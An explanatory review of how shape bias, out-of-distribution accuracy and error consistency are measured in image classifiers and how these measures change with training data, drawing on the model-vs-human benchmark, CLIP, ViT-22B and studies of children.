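# Shape Bias and Human-Like Errors in Vision Models as Training Data Grows

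## How shape bias and agreement with human errors are measured

Shape bias is the tendency to recognise an object by its shape rather than its surface pattern. People have a strong shape bias. They can recognise a cat from a line drawing, and they still see a cat when its fur is replaced with elephant skin. Image classifiers of the late 2010s, most of them trained on about a million photographs, had a much weaker one. They often failed on noisy or sketched images that people recognised at a glance, and their errors were largely unrelated to people's. Training sets have since grown to hundreds of millions or billions of images. How much of the difference between human and machine vision this growth has removed depends on what is measured: whether models rely on shape or surface pattern, how often they label unusual images correctly, or whether they get the same images wrong as people do.

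### Image classifiers, ImageNet and shortcuts

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of pixel values and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples.

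Most vision models are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Its early layers respond to edges and colour contrasts a few pixels wide, and later layers combine those responses over larger regions. ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, is the usual reference model. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 14 to 32 pixels wide, and at each layer mixes information from all patches into each one, so it can combine information from distant parts of an object from the first layer on.

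The standard training set is ImageNet, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them as narrow as a single breed of dog. Web-scale models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images, usually collected from the internet. OpenAI, for example, trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so the user writes a short text prompt for each candidate class, and CLIP picks the class whose prompt best matches the image. Researchers can also fit a new output layer to a trained model. Each method of getting a class decision from a trained model is called a readout, and two readouts of the same model can give quite different results.

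A classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training and ordinary test data but is not what the task is meant to depend on. For example, photographed cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier may use grass to identify cows and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Texture can also be a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported results for networks that could use only small windows of the image and could not relate one window to another. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. A window that small may show fur or metal but almost never an outline, so a network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning shape at all.

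### Cue-conflict images and the shape bias formula

In a normal photograph, shape and texture indicate the same class, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which cue a network used. Geirhos and colleagues tried removing the texture by using black silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse than people on both. This result is hard to interpret because a silhouette differs from a photograph in many other ways, and a network may fail on it simply because it saw nothing similar in training. The researchers therefore also made images that combine the shape of one class with a natural-looking texture from another.

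The starting images were 160 colour photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 texture images, three per category. For an animal, the texture image was typically a patch of skin or fur that filled the frame. For a man-made object, it showed many of the same object, such as bottles side by side. The set included only images that all four tested networks classified correctly, so if a network later did not use one of the cues, it was not because it had never learned that cue.

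Style transfer merged an object photograph with a texture image to make a cue-conflict image, such as a cat's contours filled with elephant skin. The technique uses a trained convolutional network. It records the network's responses to the object photograph at each position, which capture the photograph's layout. For the texture image, it records only how strongly the different responses occur together, regardless of position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture step by step to match the photograph's layout and the texture image's statistics as closely as possible. "Shape" here means all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette, and "texture" means a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place.

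For example, ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a cat a 71.1% score for "tabby cat". When the same cat was shown with elephant skin, the model's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues produced 1,280 such images and showed them to ten people, whom they told to click on the category they saw and that no answer was right or wrong. Each answer, from a person or a network, can name the shape class, the texture class or one of the 14 remaining classes. Shape bias uses the first two groups:

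shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. A score of 50% would mean choosing by shape and by texture equally often.

The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, which can badly distort comparisons. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, note that a classifier can score high by naming the shape on a few images and giving answers that match neither cue on the rest. They count 1,200 cue-conflict images rather than 1,280, possibly because they exclude the 80 whose shape and texture come from the same class. Suppose one classifier gives 600 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 400 others on those 1,200 images. Its shape bias is 600/800, or 75%. A second classifier gives 90 shape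 answers, 10 texture answers and 1,100 others. Its shape bias is 90/100, or 90%, although it named the shape on only 7.5% of the images, compared with 50% for the first.

The discarded answers matter. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of their images, which a computer made by pairing shapes and textures at random, seemed hard for both people and networks, and they plotted the share of usable answers beside the shape bias. Later papers often report only the shape bias. Critics have also questioned whether these images test human-like shape perception at all.

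### The model-vs-human experiment

Comparing errors requires people and models to classify the same images. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected such data in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* and released them with evaluation software as the model-vs-human benchmark. It contains 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. An earlier study had collected human answers for twelve of the alterations but had shown different images to different people. Those answers could be used to compute average accuracy but not to compare errors image by image, so the team collected new answers for those twelve.

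Five of the sets each use one kind of altered image: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, or photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The human answers for the edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images come from the 2018 study, with ten people for each set. The other twelve sets mostly vary the strength of an alteration. They cover loss of colour, false colours, low contrast, random pixel noise, rotation, two filters that remove either fine or coarse detail, two manipulations of the image's frequency content, and three kinds of "eidolon" distortion, which scramble local structure. Four people completed each of these twelve sets, each giving 1,120 or 1,280 answers. Laboratory studies of vision normally test few people on many trials. This allows control over the screen, viewing distance and timing that an online study cannot offer, but the human sample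 for any one alteration is small.

The participants sat in a darkened chamber 107 cm from the monitor. An image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed at once by a mask, a burst of patterned noise that interrupts further processing of the image. They then clicked on one of 16 categories: five kinds of animal (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and aeroplane) and six everyday objects (chair, bottle, knife, clock, oven and keyboard). In the 2018 study the response screen stayed up for 1.5 seconds. (The main text of that paper gives an exposure of 300 milliseconds and its appendix 200; the stated length of a whole trial adds up only with 200.)

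People see each image only briefly, which brings their task closer to what most of the tested networks do. These networks are feedforward, meaning that the image passes through the layers once, from first to last, and nothing flows back. In the brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and with time a person can move their eyes and look again. A brief glimpse followed by a mask limits both. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time, so a model that "exceeds human accuracy" on this benchmark exceeds what people manage in a fifth of a second. Longer exposure would also create a problem, according to Wolff and colleagues, because people would make fewer errors and a larger share of them would come from lapses of attention or slips of the hand, which no model of vision could be expected to reproduce.

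Networks trained on ImageNet choose among 1,000 classes, while people choose among 16 categories, so the networks' outputs have to be converted to those categories. WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, places 227 of the ImageNet classes under one of the 16 categories. A category's probability is the average of its ImageNet classes' probabilities, and the category with the highest average is the network's answer. Averaging the probabilities instead of adding them keeps a category from winning just because it contains more classes. If a network assigns 0.10 and 0.06 to two kinds of cat and 0.02 to each of ten dog breeds, "dog" has the higher sum (0.20 against 0.16) but "cat" has the higher average (0.08 against 0.02). The team decided against training a new output layer with 16 classes because the choice of training data and settings might have biased the comparison.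 A model such as CLIP needs no conversion, since one can prompt it with the 16 category names.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, the simplest of the resulting measures, is the share of correct answers on images whose statistics differ from those of the training images. It is averaged over the levels of each alteration and then over the 17 sets. The average excludes the easiest level in each graded set, because it is close to a normal photograph, and any level on which people average below 20% correct, because comparing errors with those of people who are guessing would be pointless. Wolff and colleagues put the human average at 0.72. The robustness gap is the difference between human and model accuracy on distorted images.

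### From shared answers to error consistency

Two observers, whether people or models, can have the same accuracy but fail on entirely different images. A simple way to detect this is to measure observed consistency, or observed agreement, which is the fraction of images that both get right or both get wrong. But this fraction rises with accuracy. Two observers who are each 95% correct must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never fail on the same one.

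Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Let the two accuracies be p and q. If the observers' errors are unrelated, both are right on a share pq of the images and both are wrong on a share (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives

expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the largest amount there could be. The formula is that of Cohen's kappa, which social scientists and doctors have long used to compare two people's ratings:

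kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the observers agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A negative kappa means that they agree less often than chance predicts, because one tends to succeed where the other fails. For the two observers with 95% accuracy who share no errors, expected agreement is 0.905 and observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is about −0.05.

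It helps to turn kappa into a number of images. Take two observers who are each 80% correct on 1,000 images, so that each makes 200 errors. If the errors are unrelated, the second observer fails on a fifth of the first observer's 200 errors, and they share 40. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Each further shared error adds two images to the agreement, because it leaves one more image on which both are wrong and one more on which both are right. Putting this into the formula gives

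shared errors = 40 + 160 × kappa

The observers share about 74 of their 200 errors at a kappa of 0.21, about 82 at 0.26, about 109 at 0.43, and all 200 at 1.

The three values come from the benchmark. Geirhos and colleagues measured 0.208 between people and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports 0.26 for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters trained on four billion images. That score is for the version that takes images 384 pixels wide; the versions for 224 and 560 pixels scored 0.197 and 0.281. Wolff and colleagues give 0.43 as the average between two people. In the units of the example, ViT-22B shares 8 more errors with people than the ResNet-50 does, but 27 fewer than people share with each other on average, a difference called the consistency gap.

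The figure for agreement between people varies with the study, the images and the people compared. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 0.39 for the same benchmark, which would mean 102 shared errors instead of 109. On the cue-conflict set alone, Geirhos and colleagues found 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. In a separate test of how people and models group visual elements, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average of 0.489 over 45 pairs of people, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812.

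Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer another interpretation of kappa. If one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the images and responds independently with the same accuracy on the rest, kappa equals the fraction copied. In the example, a kappa of 0.26 corresponds to copying on 260 of the 1,000 images. Both observers are wrong on 52 of those images and, by chance, on about 30 of the other 740, which again gives 82 shared errors. If the observers differ in accuracy, kappa equals the fraction copied only when the copied observer is right on exactly half of the images. A difference in accuracy also lowers the maximum possible kappa, and estimates from a limited number of trials are noisy.

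The benchmark computes kappa between a model and each person separately for each level of each alteration, then averages over people, then levels, then the 17 sets. Pooling lightly and heavily blurred pictures before computing kappa would make any two observers who did worse on heavy blur appear to share errors, even if they failed on different pictures within each level.

Kappa depends only on whether each answer was right, so a person who calls a blurred bear a dog and a model that calls it a truck count as agreeing. Similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for the claim that two observers use the same strategy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare the case to two sorting algorithms that work differently but always produce the same output. Kappa can support a stronger inference that strategies differ, and a value near 0 on images that both observers sometimes get wrong is good evidence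 of this.

### Why the three measures can move separately

The definitions of shape bias, OOD accuracy and error consistency don't require the three to rise together, though all seem to measure how human-like a classifier is. Shape bias is calculated only from answers to the cue-conflict images, and only from those answers that match one of the two cues. OOD accuracy depends on how many errors the classifier makes, regardless of which images it gets wrong. Error consistency compares which images the classifier and humans get wrong, after correcting for how many errors each makes.

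The table sets the human averages from Wolff and colleagues beside results from Jaini and colleagues.

| Observer | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
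| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, 384-pixel version | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |

The two ResNet-50 rows show shape bias rising steeply while the other two measures fall. Jaini and colleagues added random pixel noise to the images in both training and testing. This kind of noise damages fine texture more than coarse outlines, so fewer decisions would be expected to follow texture. Shape bias can then rise even if no more decisions follow shape. For example, if a hypothetical classifier went from 300 shape and 900 texture answers to 300 shape, 75 texture and 825 other answers, its shape bias would rise from 25% to 80%. The fall in accuracy from 0.56 to 0.43 is a reason to check how many answers matched neither cue before treating the 78% shape bias as a step towards human vision.

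Changing only CLIP's readout, by averaging over 80 differently worded prompts for each class instead of using one, raises OOD accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71 and lowers shape bias from 80% to 57%. Error consistency barely changes. Shape bias is therefore a property of a model together with its readout, and a comparison between two models that obtain their class decisions in different ways may partly reflect that difference.

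The clearest case of high accuracy with low error consistency is Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images and one of the 52 models Geirhos and colleagues tested. Its OOD accuracy of 0.829 was the highest in the study and well above the human average. Its observed consistency with people, 0.764, was also the highest, so by that measure alone it would have ranked as the most human-like model. After the correction for chance, however, its error consistency was 0.169, below the 0.208 of ResNet-50, and only seven models scored lower.

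*More Accurate, Less Human* reports the same separation between accuracy and agreement with people in its grouping test. SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, was more accurate than people, but its successes had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of people who got each item right. The correlation was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic.

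## Surveys of existing models trained on one million to one billion images

Researchers first measured shape bias and error consistency in networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested four such networks for shape bias in 2018. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the four, had the highest score at 43%, compared with 96% for people, so better results on ImageNet had not brought networks closer to the human score.

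Error consistency had barely improved either. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 ImageNet-trained networks with people. On cue-conflict images and edge drawings, error consistency was close to zero, and a network's ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the differences between networks. On silhouettes, agreement with people was higher and rose with ImageNet accuracy. They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers modelled on the primate visual system. Its error consistency with people on cue-conflict images, measured by kappa, was 0.066, about the same as ResNet-50's 0.068 and below AlexNet's 0.080. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

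Part of this pattern follows from how few of the images the networks got right. On the edge drawings, people averaged 87% correct and ResNet-50 only 14%. With those accuracies, a person and the network can both be right or both be wrong on at most 27% of the images, and would be on 23% by chance. Kappa therefore could not have exceeded about 0.05, even if people had recognised every drawing that ResNet-50 did. On cue-conflict images, where the study counted the shape class as the correct answer, people averaged 78% and ResNet-50 18%, so the maximum kappa is about 0.12. On silhouettes, the averages were 75% and 54%, and the maximum is about 0.55. The near-zero scores on the first two sets mostly reflect the networks' inability to do the task, which is a real difference from human vision but one that accuracy already measures.

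### The 52-model survey

By 2021, many models trained on much larger collections were available for download. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on the 17 sets of altered images in the model-vs-human benchmark. Forty were trained only on ImageNet: 24 standard convolutional networks, three vision transformers, eight self-supervised networks (which learn from images without labels), and five adversarially trained networks (trained on images with small changes designed to cause errors).

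The other 12 models were trained on more images. Six convolutional networks from the BiT-M (Big Transfer) family and two vision transformers were trained on 14 million. Noisy Student was trained on 300 million images labeled by another model, and CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the web. Two "semi-weakly supervised" (SWSL) convolutional networks were trained on 940 million.

The table gives scores for seven of the models, with the human averages from Wolff and colleagues for comparison.

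| Observer | Training images | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 0.559 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 0.501 | 0.240 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x1 | 14 million | 0.672 | 0.252 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.829 | 0.169 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 400 million | 0.708 | 0.281 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 0.677 | 0.211 |
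| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 0.698 | 0.237 |
| People (average) | – | 0.72 | 0.43 |

On average, the published scores show a much larger improvement in OOD accuracy than in error consistency, relative to the gap to humans. Mean OOD accuracy is 0.55 for the 40 ImageNet-only models and 0.70 for the 12 others, a difference that closes almost nine tenths of the gap to the human average. Mean error consistency is 0.19 for the first group and 0.23 for the second, which closes about 15% of the gap. In the earlier example of two observers with 200 errors each, that difference is about six more shared errors. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet-only group includes several very small networks, but a fairer choice of models would probably not reverse the pattern.

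Later models have not closed the consistency gap. ViT-22B was trained on ten times as many images as CLIP but does not exceed CLIP's consistency of 0.281. On a newer set of distorted images, *LAION-C* (2025) reports consistency values between 0.15 and 0.45 for a range of model families.

Changing the training method without adding images produced changes as large as those in the averages. The clearest case is adversarial training, whose strength varied across five versions of ResNet-50 in the survey. From the weakest to the strongest, error consistency rose from 0.178 to 0.240, slightly above the score of the larger SWSL model, which was trained on 940 million images. Shape bias rose as well, ending higher than that of nearly all the other models. But OOD accuracy fell from 0.545 to 0.501, and rotating images by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%. A network can therefore become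 more like people in its shape bias and errors while handling distorted images less well.

Self-supervised training made little difference by itself. All eight networks had lower error consistency than the standard ResNet-50, and most were no more robust than ordinary networks. Three versions of SimCLR did much better on noise, low contrast and images without coarse detail. Geirhos and colleagues traced this to the random crops, colour changes and blur that SimCLR applies to its training images. Ordinary supervised networks trained with the same alterations generalised equally well. The widest SimCLR network reached an OOD accuracy of 0.677 from ImageNet images alone, the same as the SWSL ResNet-50.

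### Where better accuracy brings more human-like errors

The averages in the table combine two very different results. On five of the 17 sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and low-pass filtered photographs), people were more accurate than the models. Geirhos and colleagues found that on these sets, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly, and standard convolutional networks trained on more data did better on both measures. CLIP did best, with the SWSL models close behind. On sketches, some models agreed with people almost as much as two people agreed with each other, and for the first time a few models agreed more with people than with other models.

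On the other 12 sets, the best models were more accurate than people, but errors did not become more human-like as accuracy rose. These sets include noise, low contrast, rotation, false colours, high-pass filtering and the three eidolon distortions. Because the benchmark weights each set equally, these 12 make up 71% of the overall score. A model could reach human levels of agreement on sketches and still have a low average.

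The five sets all lack reliable fine texture, which may partly explain why accuracy and agreement rise together on them. Sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings have little or no natural texture, cue-conflict images have misleading texture, and low-pass filtering removes fine texture. To do well on these sets, a model has to use outlines and other coarse structure, as people do, and it may then make errors on the same outlines that people find hard to read. But photographs repainted in the style of a painting also have misleading texture, and they are among the 12 sets on which accuracy and agreement do not rise together.

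The maximum possible kappa also contributes, since it rises as a less accurate model approaches human accuracy. But a higher maximum allows more agreement without producing it, so the improvement on the five sets does reflect a real overlap in errors. Once a model is more accurate than people, further gains increasingly come from images that people get wrong, and each of those turns an agreement into a disagreement. Still, the maximum doesn't explain Noisy Student's low score, because kappa could be as high as about 0.7 given the average accuracies of the model and of people.

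### What the regression attributes to data

Geirhos and colleagues fitted one linear regression for OOD accuracy and another for error consistency to separate the influences on each. They described each model by three yes-or-no properties: whether it was a transformer, was trained on more than ImageNet, and was self-supervised. They added a property to a regression only if it significantly improved the fit.

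Training on more data than ImageNet was the strongest predictor of both accuracy and error consistency. The p-value, the probability of seeing so large an effect if the property made no difference, was about 0.000000005 for accuracy and 0.00003 for error consistency. Transformers had significantly higher error consistency than convolutional networks (p = 0.02) but not higher accuracy, although the benefit of more data for accuracy differed between the two architectures. Self-supervision had no significant effect of its own on error consistency (p = 0.10), but it changed the effect of more data. The regressions accounted for 58% of the variation in accuracy and 50% in error consistency.

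These results are weaker evidence about the effect of the amount of data than the p-values suggest. The regression puts models trained on 14 million and 940 million images in the same category, "more than ImageNet", so it cannot show whether each further increase helps. It also treats the 52 models as independent, although the six BiT-M networks share their training data and method. The apparent interaction between data and self-supervision must depend on very few models, perhaps only CLIP, because the eight self-supervised networks were all trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a linear regression captures only linear effects and that the regression for accuracy fitted less well than the one for error consistency.

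### Why CLIP stands out

CLIP had the highest error consistency of the 52 models, and its accuracy tracked people's most closely across conditions. It also differed from a standard network in almost every respect, with more training images, text instead of class labels, a different objective and a vision transformer. Geirhos and colleagues tested separately whether each of these differences explained the results.

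They first considered whether the amount of data explained CLIP's human-like errors. Noisy Student trained on nearly as many images as CLIP and was more accurate, but its errors were much less like people's. A large training set is therefore not enough to produce human-like errors. CLIP's data may still have helped in some other way, because CLIP learned from text written by people, while Noisy Student learned from another model's predictions.

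Better labels were another possibility, because about 6% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong. The team used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained two new ResNet-50 networks on the result. One learned only CLIP's top answer for each image, and the other learned CLIP's probabilities for all the classes. Neither was much more robust or more human-like than an ordinary ResNet-50, so labelling errors are probably not what holds ImageNet networks back. The experiment does not test the value of CLIP's own training text, which describes different images and often contains far more than a class name.

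The third test concerned CLIP's objective, which trains the model to match each image with its own text rather than with the text of other images. OpenAI had trained a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer. That version did poorly on nearly every set except high-pass filtered images, so the objective alone is not enough to produce CLIP's results. Vision transformers trained without CLIP's objective did not match CLIP's results either. The ViT-B trained on ImageNet, for example, had an error consistency of 0.223. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the combination of architecture and objective matters.

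A later study with more controlled comparisons, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), reached a different conclusion about robustness. It attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to the choice of training images, rather than to the size of the training set, the use of language or the matching objective. Switching from ImageNet images to YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr, changed robustness substantially. The study measured accuracy under real-world changes in the images, not agreement with human errors, so it does not settle why CLIP's errors are unusually human-like.

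### Why ready-made models cannot isolate the amount of data

Developers who collect a larger training set usually also choose new sources of images and labels, build a larger network and train it for longer. In a survey of existing models, any of these changes could cause a difference that seems to come from the number of images.

The closest matches in the 52-model survey show little or no increase in error consistency with more data. The SWSL ResNet-50 was trained on about 700 times as many different images as the standard ResNet-50, which has the same architecture. Its OOD accuracy is much higher (0.677 against 0.559), but its error consistency is almost the same (0.211 against 0.208). For the two larger vision transformers, going from ImageNet to 14 million images raised accuracy slightly and lowered error consistency, from 0.222 to 0.206 for ViT-L and from 0.223 to 0.209 for ViT-B. Error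 consistency also varies from 0.204 to 0.252 among the six BiT-M networks, which were all trained on the same 14 million images. That range is wider than the average difference between the models with more data and those without.

Geirhos (2022) wrote in *Do machines see like humans?*, an article for general readers, that the amount of training data had mattered more than the type of model. He added that none of the most human-like models closely imitated the brain, and compared attempts to do so with building aeroplanes that have feathers. The matched models support the first claim for accuracy on distorted images but not for error consistency, which can rise, fall or stay the same when otherwise similar models are trained on more data.

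Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested how well 1,038 models recognised everyday objects from outlines broken into separate dots or short line segments. To fill gaps between existing models, they trained about half of the models themselves, mostly with smaller training sets and less computation. Fifty people took the same test in a laboratory, with 12 categories to choose from, and still recognised half the objects when only 35% of the fragments remained.

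Most models did badly, even after the researchers fitted a new output layer on 120 similar images for each level of fragmentation. With that readout, the size of the training set had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the amount of computation per image, and architecture mattered less than either. Models began to approach human accuracy only at around five billion training images. Because these results cover the whole range of training set sizes, they are stronger evidence than a comparison of ImageNet with larger datasets as a group. They still do not isolate the effect of data, since models with larger training sets also tended to use more computation, and the largest were ready-made. Lonnqvist and colleagues measured accuracy rather than error consistency, which they considered too noisy for comparing so many conditions, so their results do not show whether the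 models failed on the same objects as people.

### How much data children need

Surveys of models can show at most that very large training sets are *sufficient* for robust recognition, not that they are *necessary*. Comparing children with adults is one way to test necessity, because if human robustness came from accumulating huge numbers of images, young children should be much less robust than adults.

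Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each participant took part in one of three experiments, which used salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), eidolon distortions or cue-conflict images. The researchers presented the task as a game and showed each picture for 300 milliseconds. Children answered by pointing at one of 16 icons, with no time limit. For the noise and eidolon images, the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. This avoided showing the children impossible pictures, but it may also have favoured people over models.

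The team compared the children with five convolutional networks. They included VGG-19, an older network, because it is well known. The other four were the most robust networks of a broadly similar design at each training set size. SWAG had the largest training set, with 3.6 billion images.

Even the youngest children chose mainly by shape. The table gives each group's exact shape bias and an estimate of how many images the group had seen, both from the preprint by Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022).

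| Observer | Different images | Images including repeats | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4–6 | 4–11 million | 85–254 million | 88% |
| Children aged 7–9 | 7–17 million | 135–405 million | 91% |
| Children aged 10–12 | 10–24 million | 190–571 million | 94% |
| Children aged 13–15 | 13–32 million | 259–779 million | 93% |
| Adults | 34–84 million | 675 million–2 billion | 97% |
| VGG-19 | 1.3 million | 95 million | 8% |
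| ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 115 million | 26% |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | 57% |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million | 56% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | 45% |

Among these models, shape bias rises from ImageNet to 14 million images and then stops rising. The preprint reports 45% shape and 65% texture answers for SWAG, which add up to 110%, so its true shape bias may be 35%. One or two models at each size are too few to establish a trend, but a model trained on billions of images can still choose by texture about half the time or more.

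The youngest children were less accurate than adults even on undistorted pictures. Much of the difference came from particular categories. They recognised 36% of the clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on aeroplanes and cars. As the distortions grew stronger, their accuracy fell in roughly the same proportion as adults' did, and they outperformed both ImageNet-trained networks on distorted images. SWAG was the only model that was about as robust as the 13- to 15-year-olds and had, on every estimate, seen more images than they had.

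Huber and colleagues estimated how many images people have seen by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and makes around 2.56 fixations a second, or 254 million in total. Counting each fixation as a new image gives the highest estimate. Since consecutive fixations often show nearly the same scene, the team also divided the total by 3, 24 and 60. They described dividing by 60 as counting one new image a minute, but at 2.56 fixations a second it counts one every 23 seconds. Counting one a minute would give a lower estimate.

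For each model, the team counted both the different images in the training set and the total shown during training, including repeats. They suggested comparing the two lower human estimates with the first count and the two higher ones with the second, as the table does. Counting repeats, ResNeXt was shown about as many images as a four- to six-year-old has seen but was clearly less robust, and SWAG was shown about nine times the highest estimate for a 13- to 15-year-old. BiT-M is the exception if repeats are excluded, because its 14 million images then fall within the range for children and its robustness was similar to that of a six- or seven-year-old.

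Huber and colleagues acknowledge that fixations and training photographs are not equivalent. Children see a continuous scene, choose where to look, and can touch and move the objects they see. They may also have evolved useful assumptions about the visual world, and imagination or dreaming may give them further practice. Any of these could explain why they need fewer images. The study cannot show how children's robustness first develops, because by the age of four they have already had years to learn. But it does make it unlikely that people become robust simply by seeing as many images as the largest models do.

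Children's errors also resembled those of adults. On the noisy images, young children's errors matched adults' more closely than the models' errors did, with error consistency averaging 0.361 between people from different age groups and 0.127 between people and models.

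## Training runs with billions of images and parameters

Two years after the 52-model survey, a team at Google tested a much larger model on the same 17 sets of altered images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, ViT-22B, which has more than five times as many parameters as the largest earlier vision transformer, ViT-e. The team trained it on about four billion images from JFT, a Google image collection with 30,000 partly machine-made labels, and went through the set roughly three times. Counting repeats, the model processed nearly 12 billion images, about six times the highest estimate of how many an adult has seen.

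The team then fine-tuned ViT-22B on ImageNet, training it further on the dataset's labeled photographs to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They made three versions, for images 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. Each version cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so the 224-pixel version processes 256 patches and the 560-pixel version processes 1,600.

### Three versions of ViT-22B

The three versions have the same JFT training, but their scores differ widely. The table gives the results Jaini and colleagues list for them and for CLIP. Accuracy mismatch measures how far a model's accuracy is above or below people's on each kind of image, so a smaller number is more human-like.

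| Model | OOD accuracy | Accuracy mismatch | Observed consistency | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B, 224 pixels | 0.837 | 0.030 | 0.781 | 0.197 |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 0.798 | 0.018 | 0.783 | 0.258 |
| ViT-22B, 560 pixels | 0.639 | 0.022 | 0.739 | 0.281 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 0.550 | 0.054 | 0.688 | 0.257 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 0.708 | 0.023 | 0.758 | 0.281 |

Djolonga and colleagues report that ViT-22B set new records on every measure in the benchmark, though no single version set them all. The 224-pixel version had the highest OOD accuracy, the 384-pixel version came closest to people's accuracies, and the 560-pixel version had the highest error consistency. The 384-pixel version also had a shape bias of 87%, compared with 20–30% for most earlier models and 96% for people.

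The errors of the most accurate version are the least human-like. Its error consistency is 0.197, below the 0.208 of a ResNet-50 trained on 1.3 million images. OOD accuracy is 20 percentage points lower in the 560-pixel version than in the 224-pixel version, but error consistency is 0.084 higher. That increase is about twice the average difference between the ImageNet-only models and the models trained on more data in the 2021 survey. Changing the input resolution at the end of training can therefore affect error consistency more than a large increase in training data seems to.

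The maximum possible kappa explains only part of the rise. This maximum, calculated from the average accuracies of the model and of people, increases by about a fifth, from about 0.67 for the 224-pixel version to 0.82 for the 560-pixel version, while the score increases by more than two fifths. Djolonga and colleagues do not explain the effect. The benchmark's pictures are only 224 pixels wide, so the larger versions presumably received enlarged copies, in which each patch covers a smaller part of the object and of any distortion. This might contribute to the rise, but nobody has shown that it does.

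The 384-pixel version has almost the same error consistency as CLIP with one prompt, and the 560-pixel version has the same error consistency as CLIP with 80 prompts, although CLIP is at least 50 times smaller. A very large increase in both size and data was therefore not enough to beat CLIP's score. Error consistency could still be rising with scale, because the two models also differ in their labels, training objective and readout. In the same table, only Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, scores higher, at 0.309.

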